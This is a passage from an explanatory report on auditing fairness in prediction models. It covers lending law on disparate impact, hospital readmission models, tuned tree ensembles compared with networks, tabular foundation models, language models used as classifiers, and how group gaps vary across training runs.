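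Average profits can mislead, however. If the lender applies the same 10% limit to everyone, but most approved borrowers in group A have a 2% risk and most in group B a 9% risk, a typical loan will earn $86 in group A and $37 in group B. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the lender is more lenient with group B. The comparison works best for loans near the cutoff. If interest rates rise with risk, the auditor also has to account for that.

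A profit audit can show whether a lender holds groups to different standards. Unlike a search for alternatives, it cannot show whether another model would serve the lender equally well and approve more people from group B. The network in the illustrative example could therefore pass a profit audit and still be open to challenge because of the alternative network.

### The law as of December 2026

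For almost 50 years, federal rules allowed disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers consumer and business credit. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change.

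The CFPB (2026) then issued a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. It removes the "effects test", a reference to disparate impact that had been in the regulations since 1977, and states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

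It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, according to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for NCLC, which represents them. Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

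Mortgages differ because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change this because it interprets only ECOA.

State law can also apply. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association asked a federal court in September to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

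That argument could affect how lenders search for alternatives. Blattner and Spiess note that some lenders already avoid methods that use race during training because they fear breaking the ban on treating applicants differently by race. In their tests, companies could still find fairer models without race data for the new set of applicants, but reaching the same level of fairness lowered the AUC by a further 0.01 to 0.02.

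## Readmission after surgery: four model classes on one patient register

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients get extra attention, such as a phone call in the first week at home. A high score usually helps a patient, unlike a high default score, which can lead a lender to refuse a loan. In *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest and XGBoost to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. All four models used the same American register of operations, which covered 112,077 patients treated between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 67.2% were white, 9.2% were black, 5.6% were listed as "other" and 18% had no recorded race.

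In every model, AUC, false positive rates and false negative rates differed significantly between the race groups. The researchers also applied the 80% rule, which compares groups' rates of favourable predictions, as the adverse impact ratio does in lending. A model failed if the ratio of these rates fell outside a range of about 0.80 to 1.25, according to Ahmed (2026), whose review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* discusses the study in detail.

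| | Logistic regression | MLP | Random forest | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Other" group fails the 80% rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black patients pass the 80% rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Other" group has the lowest false positive rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Other" group has more missed cases than black patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

According to Ahmed, the MLP had the smallest disparities of the four models. Black patients had a higher false positive rate than white patients in some but not all of the models.

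When a model produces few false alarms but many missed cases for a group, that group's scores are usually low. All four models produced few false alarms in the "other" group, so the cause is more likely to be in the records than in any one model class. Perhaps these patients were readmitted less often, or their records lacked more of the information that predicts readmission.

The 80% rule can't distinguish between these explanations, and even a perfect model can fail it. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* tested a clinical score and two AI models that read heart ultrasounds on the same 3,416 heart-failure patients. The target disease affected 19% of black patients and 3% to 5% of other groups. A perfect test would therefore flag black patients about four to six times as often, far outside the permitted range. All three tools met the study's standard on missed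 cases for black patients.

The result also depends on which prediction counts as favourable. Suppose a model flags 30% of white patients and 22.5% of the "other" group. If a flag brings extra care, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails. If surgeons instead use the model to decide who is fit for an operation, a low-risk prediction is the favourable one, so the ratio is 77.5/70, or 1.11, and the model passes.

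### Could the differences be due to chance?

The "other" category contains about 6,280 patients. In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Predict Readmission* (2022), which used the same register, 10.8% of patients returned to hospital after colorectal surgery. At that rate, the category would include about 680 readmissions. If the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, the test set would contain about 136 of them.

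With so few readmissions and false negative rates around 40%, the gap in those rates between the "other" group and black patients would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A measured ratio of 0.75 on the 80% rule would have a rough 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.83, so a group could fail in the test data even if its true ratio was above 0.80. An unusual sample of patients would affect every model tested on it, so the four failures aren't separate confirmations.

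Ranking the models is harder still, because a significant difference between race groups within each model doesn't show that the MLP's gaps are smaller than the logistic regression's. If the two models disagreed about 27 of the 136 readmitted patients, chance alone could separate their false negative rates in that group by 7 or 8 points. An auditor can check whether the models' gaps differ by more than chance by resampling the test patients many times and recomputing both models' gaps on each sample.

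The patients with no recorded race outnumber the black and "other" groups combined. If race is missing equally often in every group, this matters little, because even if a group's unrecorded members had a false negative rate 10 points higher than its recorded members, they would raise the group's overall rate by only 1.8 points. But if half of the unrecorded patients belonged in the "other" category, the audit would have measured only 38% of that group.

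Ahmed adds that some patients in the "other" category may have had their race misclassified. Random mistakes would make the category look more like the rest of the register, so they would tend to hide a gap rather than create one. Mistakes that are more common at certain hospitals could create a gap, because the category would then partly identify those hospitals. Lucas and colleagues caution that hospital and surgeon characteristics, which the register doesn't record, may have affected their results.

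### When each model has its own cutoff

Only about one patient in nine returns to hospital, so a well-calibrated model with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag almost nobody. Researchers therefore lower the cutoff or give readmitted patients extra weight in training. If they do this separately for each model, the choice of cutoff can create a difference between models or hide one.

Suppose a logistic regression and a network give identical scores to 2,000 patients, and the scores are perfectly calibrated:

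| Score | Group A: patients (readmitted) | Group B: patients (readmitted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 200 (60) | 100 (30) |
| 0.15 | 300 (45) | 400 (60) |
| 0.05 | 500 (25) | 500 (25) |

The gaps depend on where the cutoff falls:

| Cutoff | Flagged, A / B | Ratio of B to A | False negative rate, A / B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 20% / 10% | 0.50 | 54% / 74% |
| 0.10 | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 19% / 22% |

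An auditor who used a cutoff of 0.20 for the logistic regression and 0.10 for the network would report that the network had almost eliminated a 20-point gap, even though the two models are the same. The lower cutoff also hides a difference that could matter in practice. If the hospital has staff to call only 300 patients, it will call those with a score of 0.30, and twice as many will come from group A. Comparing both models at 300 calls would avoid the auditor's mistake.

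Cutoffs can't account for everything Lucas and colleagues found, because AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also differed between race groups. But cutoffs could still affect the ranking of the four models. The case for the MLP would be stronger if its gaps were also the smallest when every model flagged the same number of patients.

A study of suicide attempts shows how much this choice can matter. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression to primary-care visits twice, once with extra weight on the rare visits that preceded an attempt and once without. The AUC was 0.76 both times, but the unweighted model identified 9% of those visits and the weighted model 55%. The share of other visits wrongly flagged was almost none without the weighting and 12% with it. The extra weight acts much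 like a lower cutoff, as downsampling did in the travel survey.

Changing the cutoff affects some models much less than others. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) audited four models, including an MLP, that predict whether people will stay in outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. The MLP's scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, so moving the cutoff had less effect on its predictions. An auditor who adjusts cutoffs to equalise error rates may therefore find a network harder to correct than a model with more evenly spread scores.

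Lucas's dissertation, *A framework for fair and robust clinical risk prediction* (2026), covers colorectal readmission again, along with two other clinical tasks. In all three, closeness to the decision boundary was the main reason individual predictions were difficult.

### A simulation with a linear rule

With real patients, nobody knows the true relation between the inputs and readmission. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating 1,000 patients. They generated readmissions from a logistic formula with four inputs: age, body mass index, sex and whether the patient had another illness. Being male lowered the formula's weighted sum by 0.30. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 700 patients and tested both on the other 300.

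| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 67.7% |
| Selection-rate gap, women minus men | 17.4 points | 7.1 points |
| True positive rate, women / men | 70.6% / 45.0% | 60.8% / 53.3% |
| Selection-rate gap, average over five splits | 22.6 ± 10.6 | 17.6 ± 5.9 |

The logistic regression's gap is probably larger because the true formula gives men a lower risk than otherwise similar women, so a model that recovers the formula will flag fewer men. Misspecification can't explain the larger gap, because the true formula was itself a logistic regression. The forest followed the formula less closely. It relied mostly on age and body mass index and gave sex an importance of only 0.039. Tuning the forest raised its accuracy to 70.7% and widened its gap in true positive rates to 11.1 points. The forest's smaller gap may therefore result from weaker predictions,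 as with the logistic regression in the admissions example.

The logistic regression also overestimated the effect of sex, giving it a weight of −0.73 instead of −0.30. Alu and colleagues repeated the exercise with true weights from −0.10 to −0.80, and each fitted weight was too large in magnitude by 0.28 to 0.43. With 700 patients, the typical error should be about 0.17 in either direction. Estimates from five independent samples would very rarely all be this far off in the same direction, so the datasets probably shared the same random draws. Part of the 17.4-point gap may therefore be due to chance in one set of simulated patients.

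The difference between the two models is also uncertain. Judging by the published percentages, the test set contained 51 women and 60 men who were readmitted. The logistic regression correctly identified 36 of these women and 27 of these men, while the forest identified 31 women and 32 men. The whole difference between the models' gaps in true positive rates therefore comes from five women and five men. Over the five splits, the 95% intervals for the selection-rate gap were 9 to 36 points for the logistic regression and 10 to 25 points for the forest.

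Alu and colleagues report that the logistic regression's gap in true positive rates was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the forest's was not (p = 0.57). These results don't show that the two gaps differ. Their conclusion that an interpretable model isn't automatically fair is well supported, but the evidence that the forest is fairer is weak.

### Other comparisons on the same patients

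In a study of lupus, logistic regression and XGBoost were almost equally balanced between groups when they had useful inputs. *A fair machine learning model to predict flares of systemic lupus erythematosus* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 28,433 patients to predict flares, or periods of worsening symptoms, over the next three months. The table shows each group's false negative rate divided by the rate for white patients, so a value below 1 means the model missed a smaller share of that group's flares than of white patients' flares.

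| Inputs | Black / white: logistic regression | Black / white: XGBoost | Hispanic / white: logistic regression | Hispanic / white: XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Clinical and neighbourhood | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.24 |

The groups had similar flare rates (18.5% of white patients, 19.2% of black patients and 17.8% of Hispanic patients), so differences in base rates had little effect on the error rates. The two models differed only when they used neighbourhood data alone, such as local income and unemployment. XGBoost's AUC was then 0.54, barely better than guessing. Weak inputs tend to give most patients similar scores, so a small shift in one group's scores can move many of its members across the cutoff. XGBoost was closer to equality for black patients, while logistic regression was closer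 for Hispanic patients.

*Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, which also used logistic regression and XGBoost, reported larger imbalances among heart-failure patients. The false negative rate for black patients was 0.78 times the rate for white patients in one form of the disease, and the rate for Hispanic patients was 1.22 times the rate for white patients in another. An audit that pooled patients with the two forms could miss both imbalances.

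Neither of these studies included a deep network. *Towards machine learning fairness in classifying multicategory causes of deaths* did compare logistic regression with an MLP and three other models, on 515 people with colorectal cancer. All five performed unequally across age, sex and racial groups, and most did worse on the largest groups, the opposite of what a shortage of data on minorities would produce. But many of the comparisons must rest on only a few people, because the patients were divided among several causes of death and several groups.

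Wang and colleagues used far more data, from treatment episodes across the United States. Their four models were similarly accurate overall but had different error rates within patient groups. The models tended to overestimate the chance that black patients would leave treatment early. Methods for reducing the gaps often raised error rates for other groups or lowered overall performance.

Josselyn and colleagues trained logistic regression and several deep networks, but checked performance by race and sex only for the best models. On primary-care visits, their MLP had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for logistic regression. A comparison by race would have meant little anyway, because Black patients made only 3,698 of the 112,545 primary-care visits in the test set, and at the average rate only about five of those visits would have preceded a suicide attempt.

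The choice of model can also depend on where the hospital is. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared several readmission scores in Maryland and Florida. In both states, white patients had more false negatives and black patients had more false positives. The racial gap in false negative rates was smallest for a retrained government model in Maryland and for the LACE index in Florida. A modified HOSPITAL score had the smallest racial gap in false positive rates in both states.

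## Tuned baselines on census, court and student data

Most of the comparisons so far used only a few settings for each kind of model, so a network can look fairer than a logistic regression just because the researchers chose better settings for it. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, reduced this problem by tuning every model, that is, training it with many settings and comparing the results. They trained more than 340,000 configurations from 17 model classes on eight tabular datasets. Logistic regression, support vector machines and a plain MLP were the baselines. The other classes were four kinds of tree ensemble, three fairness methods built on gradient boosting, and seven kinds of network trained to do well on badly served groups.

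The researchers split each dataset into four groups using two attributes, usually race and sex. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group, and accuracy disparity, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies.

Neither measure separates false positives from false negatives, and the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the disadvantaged one. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a high income. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is correct for 70% of men and 90% of women, so men are the worst-off group by accuracy, even though the model misses every high-earning woman.

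### Logistic regression, an MLP and XGBoost

The table shows the best worst-group accuracy, in per cent, across all configurations of each model. Gardner and colleagues plot accuracy disparity but don't tabulate it, so the figures in parentheses give a lower limit on the disparity of the most accurate configuration. They are the best overall accuracy minus the best worst-group accuracy. The test-set sizes are approximate.

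| Dataset and outcome | Test set | Logistic regression | MLP | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census, income | 166,000 | 78.5 (3.0) | 79.1 (3.0) | 79.6 (2.8) |
| Census, public health insurance | 114,000 | 71.8 (5.0) | 73.8 (4.4) | 74.4 (4.6) |
| University of Michigan, course grades | 56,000 | 72.0 (1.9) | 72.1 (2.2) | 73.6 (1.2) |
| Health survey, diabetes | 17,600 | 84.9 (4.6) | 85.4 (4.3) | 86.8 (3.1) |
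| Adult (1994 census), income | 8,100 | 80.8 (4.4) | 81.4 (4.3) | 83.6 (3.9) |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 720 | 64.4 (5.6) | 71.5 (0.9) | 71.1 (1.4) |
| Communities and Crime, high crime rate | 200 | 75.4 (9.0) | 78.7 (9.2) | 83.6 (5.8) |
| German Credit, credit risk | 100 | 72.7 (9.3) | 75.0 (7.0) | 81.8 (6.2) |

The MLP had higher worst-group accuracy than logistic regression on all eight datasets, but the 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate on only one, public health insurance. They are separate there as long as the worst group makes up at least 7% of the test set, which is very likely with only four groups. On census income, the intervals would overlap slightly even if the worst group made up 40% of the test set. On COMPAS, the difference is 7 points, but the intervals would be separate only if the worst group included about 660 of the 720 people in the test set.

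(These are rough calculations from the test-set sizes, since the published tables don't include intervals. They are also conservative, because both models make predictions about the same people. A test that looked only at the people on whom the models disagree could detect smaller differences.)

XGBoost beat the logistic regression on every dataset, by 1.1 to 9.1 points, and its lower limit on disparity was smaller each time. It also beat the MLP on every dataset except COMPAS. An auditor who compares a network only with a logistic regression could therefore conclude that the network serves the worst group about as well as the data allow, even though a tree ensemble would serve that group better. This is a good reason to train a tree ensemble as a third reference model.

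Some of XGBoost's lead on the small datasets may be luck. The published lists contain 8 settings for logistic regression, 405 for the MLP and 1,944 for XGBoost, and a model tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. On German Credit, XGBoost's best overall accuracy was 88% and logistic regression's was 82%, a difference of six people.

### Networks trained for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

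$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\, g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $g$ for a group and $\ell$ for the loss on one person. Other methods in the study don't need to know the groups. Some concentrate on the people with the largest losses, whoever they are. Another, called maximum weighted loss discrepancy (MWLD), adds a penalty when losses vary a lot from person to person.

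Gardner and colleagues' main finding is that tree ensembles match or beat these networks, although the trees are not trained for fairness or for any particular group. On census income, public health insurance and course grades, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than Group DRO. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was lower than even the plain MLP's on five of the eight datasets.

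There are a few exceptions, but none is larger than the sampling error. In the published tables, gradient boosting with a fairness constraint reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.5% on Adult, compared with 83.7% for the best ordinary tree ensemble. MWLD reached 72.9% on COMPAS, compared with 71.8%. (The text of the paper names different exceptions, a robust network on Adult and the fairness constraint on Communities and Crime, and also describes them as not statistically significant.)

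Users of robust training methods often choose the configuration with the lowest average loss among the worst-predicted people. Robust networks chosen this way could have much lower worst-group accuracy than those chosen for overall accuracy, while for trees the two rules gave similar results.

Gardner and colleagues don't know why the trees do so well, but they think the most likely reason is that trees predict tabular data well in general, which helps every group. Trees may also be better suited to differences between subgroups, or the benefit may come from averaging or adding up many trees. The experiments can't separate the effect of the model's form from the effect of its training, because the robust training methods need a model whose output changes smoothly with its weights and so can't be used on trees.

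A simple linear model can be a better baseline than boosted trees on some court data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared CatBoost, another gradient boosting method, with SLIM, a linear scoring system that adds up small whole-number points. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of about 70%, but SLIM had smaller differences in error rates between groups.

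### How much tuning matters

Gardner and colleagues also report results for tree ensembles with default settings, which did much worse than tuned ones on small datasets. Tuning raised XGBoost's worst-group accuracy from 55% to 82% on German Credit and from 75% to 84% on Communities and Crime. It made no difference on the large census income dataset.

With default settings, XGBoost had lower worst-group accuracy than the tuned MLP on five of the eight datasets, but after tuning it was lower on only one. An audit that tuned only the MLP would therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion from one that tuned both about which model has the higher worst-group accuracy.

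Tuning trees also takes much less time and money. On the census income data, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, or about 7 seconds each, while 3,250 runs of one robust network took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each. These times per run are approximate because the published lists contain fewer settings than the stated number of runs for both models. At the cloud prices Gardner and colleagues used, the tree runs cost about $74 and the network runs about $10,000. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore tune a tree ensemble thoroughly but may be unable to finish tuning a network.

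Tuning for overall accuracy usually also improves accuracy for the worst group. Across datasets and methods, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87. But accuracy was a poor guide to other kinds of measures, so an auditor who wants a small gap in selection rates can't assume that the most accurate configuration has one.

### The effect on claims for fairness methods

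How effective a fairness method looks can depend on which unmitigated model it is compared with. In Gardner and colleagues' tables, MWLD had higher worst-group accuracy than both logistic regression and the plain MLP on all eight datasets, by an average of 3.3 and 1.2 points respectively. But it beat XGBoost only on COMPAS, and was 1.0 point behind on average. A researcher who reported only the first two comparisons would show MWLD improving on the baseline every time, although a user could do better on average by switching to XGBoost.

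The plain MLP is still the right baseline for measuring the effect of the MWLD penalty, because the two networks differ only in how they are trained. XGBoost is the baseline for judging whether anyone should use the method on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing helps measure the penalty's effect, while Gardner and colleagues' results are more useful for deciding whether to use the method.

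Tuning matters for images too. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods with a carefully tuned unmitigated network on seven image datasets. To choose that network, they recorded the accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ of every configuration in the two groups and took the configuration with the smallest distance

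$$d = \sqrt{(a_1^* - a_1)^2 + (a_2^* - a_2)^2}$$

where $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ are the best accuracies that any configuration achieved in each group. This avoids choosing a baseline that does well on average by neglecting one group. They then looked for fairness methods that narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy in either group.

Most methods didn't reliably beat the tuned network. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images and often improved both fairness and accuracy. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that updates the network's weights) and its learning rate also affected the gaps considerably. If a fairness paper uses the same settings for every method, one method may look better because the settings happen to suit it.

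### Complexity within a model class

The studies so far compare one class of model with another, but an auditor could also ask whether making a single kind of model more complex widens the gaps between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) tests this on decision trees that predict income from census data. It measures "equal treatment" rather than error rates. The test splits each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, known as Shapley values. A second model, the inspector, then predicts a person's protected group from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the inputs contribute differently to the tree's predictions for different groups.

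Trees of depth one or two gave the inspector little information. As the trees grew deeper, its predictions improved and then levelled off. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reported the same pattern before the thesis did, and the measure comes from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023).

Part of the increase with depth may come from the tree using more of the available information, so the increase doesn't show that deeper trees make more unequal mistakes. A tree with one question uses only one input, so every other contribution is zero and the inspector has only one number to use. A model that gave everyone the same score would treat groups perfectly equally by this measure, like the college's logistic regression that admitted every applicant.

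Networks don't show the same pattern. Tan, Hu and Zhang found no steady trend in fairness as image networks went from 18 to 101 layers. Larger versions of image-and-text models weren't reliably fairer than smaller ones either. On salary data, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) found similar fairness scores for networks with one, two and three hidden layers, but it measured whether similar people get similar predictions, not gaps between groups. In the travel survey, extra layers did narrow the gaps, but that could be because the networks memorised households.

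### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network that learns to make predictions from tables in general, usually by training on huge numbers of artificial datasets. An analyst gives it labelled records along with new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. These models are now often more accurate than tuned tree ensembles, so an auditor may want to know whether they also change the gaps between groups.

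In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2, with logistic regression and XGBoost. They built 120 tasks from US census data by combining five outcomes, three attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. They also ran 12 tasks on other datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. The table shows average gaps in percentage points. The error gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

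| | Census: accuracy | Census: selection-rate gap | Census: error gap | Other: accuracy | Other: selection-rate gap | Other: error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 78.4% | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 78.0% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 79.3% | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 79.6% | 10.1 | 9.7 |

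Kenfack and colleagues' averages hardly support their conclusion that the foundation models' accuracy comes with a substantial loss of fairness. On the census tasks, TabICLv2 was 4.3 points more accurate than logistic regression, while its selection-rate gap was only 1.3 points larger and its error gap 0.6 points larger. On the other tasks, its error gap was smaller than logistic regression's. The classical models also ran with default settings, and Gardner and colleagues' results suggest that tuning XGBoost would bring its accuracy closer to that of the foundation models.

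The choice of baseline also matters when judging FairTFM, the researchers' own method. During training, it treats a random column of each artificial table as the protected attribute and penalises the network for keeping information about it. With a moderate penalty, its accuracy on the census tasks was 72.9% and its selection-rate gap was 7.7 points. That gap is 3 points narrower than logistic regression's, with no loss of accuracy, but FairTFM is about 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5. The most informative comparison is with the same small network trained without the fairness parts. On ten tasks, that version had similar accuracy and larger gaps, which is good evidence that the method itself has an effect.

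Two models can have the same selection-rate gap but very different error gaps. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) compared an earlier version of TabPFN with logistic regression, a random forest and an MLP. On a bank dataset of 5,000 customers, logistic regression and TabPFN both had a selection-rate gap of 10 points between education groups, but the error gap was 58 points for logistic regression and 9 for TabPFN. TabPFN was right 99% of the time and logistic regression 95%. Because TabPFN made so few errors, its selection-rate gap probably reflects the difference in base rates between the groups.

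This advantage didn't hold on every dataset. The researchers removed 70% of the training records for particular subgroups, such as women who work long hours in the Adult data. TabPFN's error gap was then smaller than logistic regression's on the bank data (18 points against 33), but larger on records from law students (33 against 27). Even good training on artificial tables can't make up for people missing from the labelled records that an analyst gives a foundation model.

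*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied fairness methods to the records given to three tabular foundation models, and TabPFN generally had the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can also predict an outcome from a table row written out as text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared this approach with classical models on Adult, COMPAS and a set of credit-card records. Their classical baseline is an average over logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a deep network, so it can't show how logistic regression and the network differ. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples. Each cell shows the classical average first and the language model second.

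| Data and attribute | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | True positive rate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | 84.9% / 76.8% | 18.1 / 26.2 | 9.6 / 17.9 |
| Adult, race | 84.9% / 76.7% | 9.8 / 21.3 | 7.7 / 16.1 |
| COMPAS, sex | 64.6% / 64.2% | 28.4 / 23.6 | 22.1 / 14.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 64.6% / 64.3% | 28.7 / 60.8 | 23.6 / 77.8 |
| Credit, sex | 81.3% / 77.9% | 2.1 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 19.4 |
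| Credit, age | 81.3% / 77.9% | 5.3 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 2.3 |

The language model had larger gaps on four of the six tasks and smaller ones on two. Its gap for race on COMPAS was extreme, at 78 points for GPT-4o-mini compared with 24 for the classical models, which were close to the 21 points for the COMPAS score itself. Not reoffending counts as the positive outcome in this task, so these figures, from the last column, also measure the gap in how often people who didn't reoffend were wrongly flagged. The language model was just as accurate as the classical models, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

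After further training on the full dataset, the gap in the last column of the COMPAS race task fell only to 62 points for GPT-4o-mini, but was 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The choice of language model mattered more here than the choice between a language model and a classical one.

The researchers also tried four stronger language models on Adult, including GPT-5. Without examples, the models' selection-rate gaps between men and women ranged from 25 to 45 points, compared with an average of 18 for the classical models. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the results may not apply to the best language models of late 2026.

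Earlier studies were often more favourable to language models, and Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the test data. Those studies used balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When the researchers switched from a balanced test set to a random sample of Adult, the average selection-rate gap between men and women rose from 7 to 16 points, while the average gap in true positive rates hardly changed. The rise is expected because balancing removes the difference in base rates, and an accurate model then selects men and women about equally often.

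A tuned classical model is less useful as a baseline when it has few labelled records to train on. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared language models with CatBoost trained on only 50 examples. They found that rewriting the instructions or choosing the examples carefully could bring selection rates closer together. Those gains may be useful to an organisation just starting to collect data, but they don't show how the language models would compare with a classical model trained on thousands of records.

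An auditor without labelled records still has to check that a language model can do the task. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that a small open model ranked people well on census tasks but poorly on mortgage and diabetes data. A small gap between groups on those last two datasets would therefore be weak evidence that the model is fair.

Language models may have a clearer advantage when the records include written notes. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) predicted which of four kinds of housing 471 homeless people would reach. A random forest trained on the table was right 61% of the time. A large Llama model trained on the same task was right 70% of the time without the outreach workers' notes and 69% with summaries of them. The average difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall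 rate was 7.1 points for both the forest and Llama without the notes, but 2.1 points for Llama with the summaries.

The notes may contain information about people whom the table describes badly, as the question difficulties did in the knowledge-tracing study, though there the extra information widened the gap. The evidence is thin because the test set held only about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so only around 14 were women, spread over four outcomes. If three of those women ended up in permanent housing, changing the prediction for one of them would shift the women's true positive rate for that outcome by 33 percentage points.

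## How far measured gaps move between runs of the same model

Retraining a deep network on the same data with the same settings can change the measured gap between groups. A logistic regression trained to convergence gives the same gap each time. An auditor who compares one run of each could therefore mistake an unusual run of the network for a difference between the two kinds of model.

### Why only the network depends on the seed

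Training a regularised logistic regression means minimising its loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$J(\beta) = \sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{s_i}) - y_i s_i\right] + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2, \qquad s_i = x_i^\top\beta$$

If $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person $i$, the curvature of $J$ in any direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(x_i^\top v)^2 + 2\lambda$$

The sum is never negative and $2\lambda$ is always positive, so $J$ is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training that continues until it reaches that point gives the same weights from any start. (Software that stops early can still give slightly different answers.)

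The two-unit network in the admissions example shows why this argument fails for networks. Its hidden units have input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the two weights leaves every score unchanged, so both versions have the same, lowest possible loss. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network gives everyone a score of 0.3. The loss is higher there, so it can't be shaped like a bowl.

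Larger networks can also make different predictions when retrained with a different seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, and both can affect the final weights.

### Separating the seed from the sample

Both kinds of model still depend on which people are in the training and test data. If an auditor trains a network with $K$ seeds on the same data and averages the gaps, the variance of that average is roughly

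$$\sigma^2_{\text{test}} + \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K}$$

The random seed doesn't change the gap measured for a fully trained logistic regression. For models whose gap does vary with the seed, averaging over more seeds reduces only that variation, so a small standard deviation over seeds doesn't mean that the gap would be similar in another sample of people.

Each source of variation needs its own experiment. To estimate the effect of the seed, the auditor retrains the network on the same data and tests every run on the same people. To estimate the effect of the test sample, the auditor keeps the trained model and uses a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing people from the test set at random with replacement and recomputing the gap each time. To estimate the effect of the training sample, the auditor retrains on bootstrap samples of the training data and again tests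 every run on the same people.

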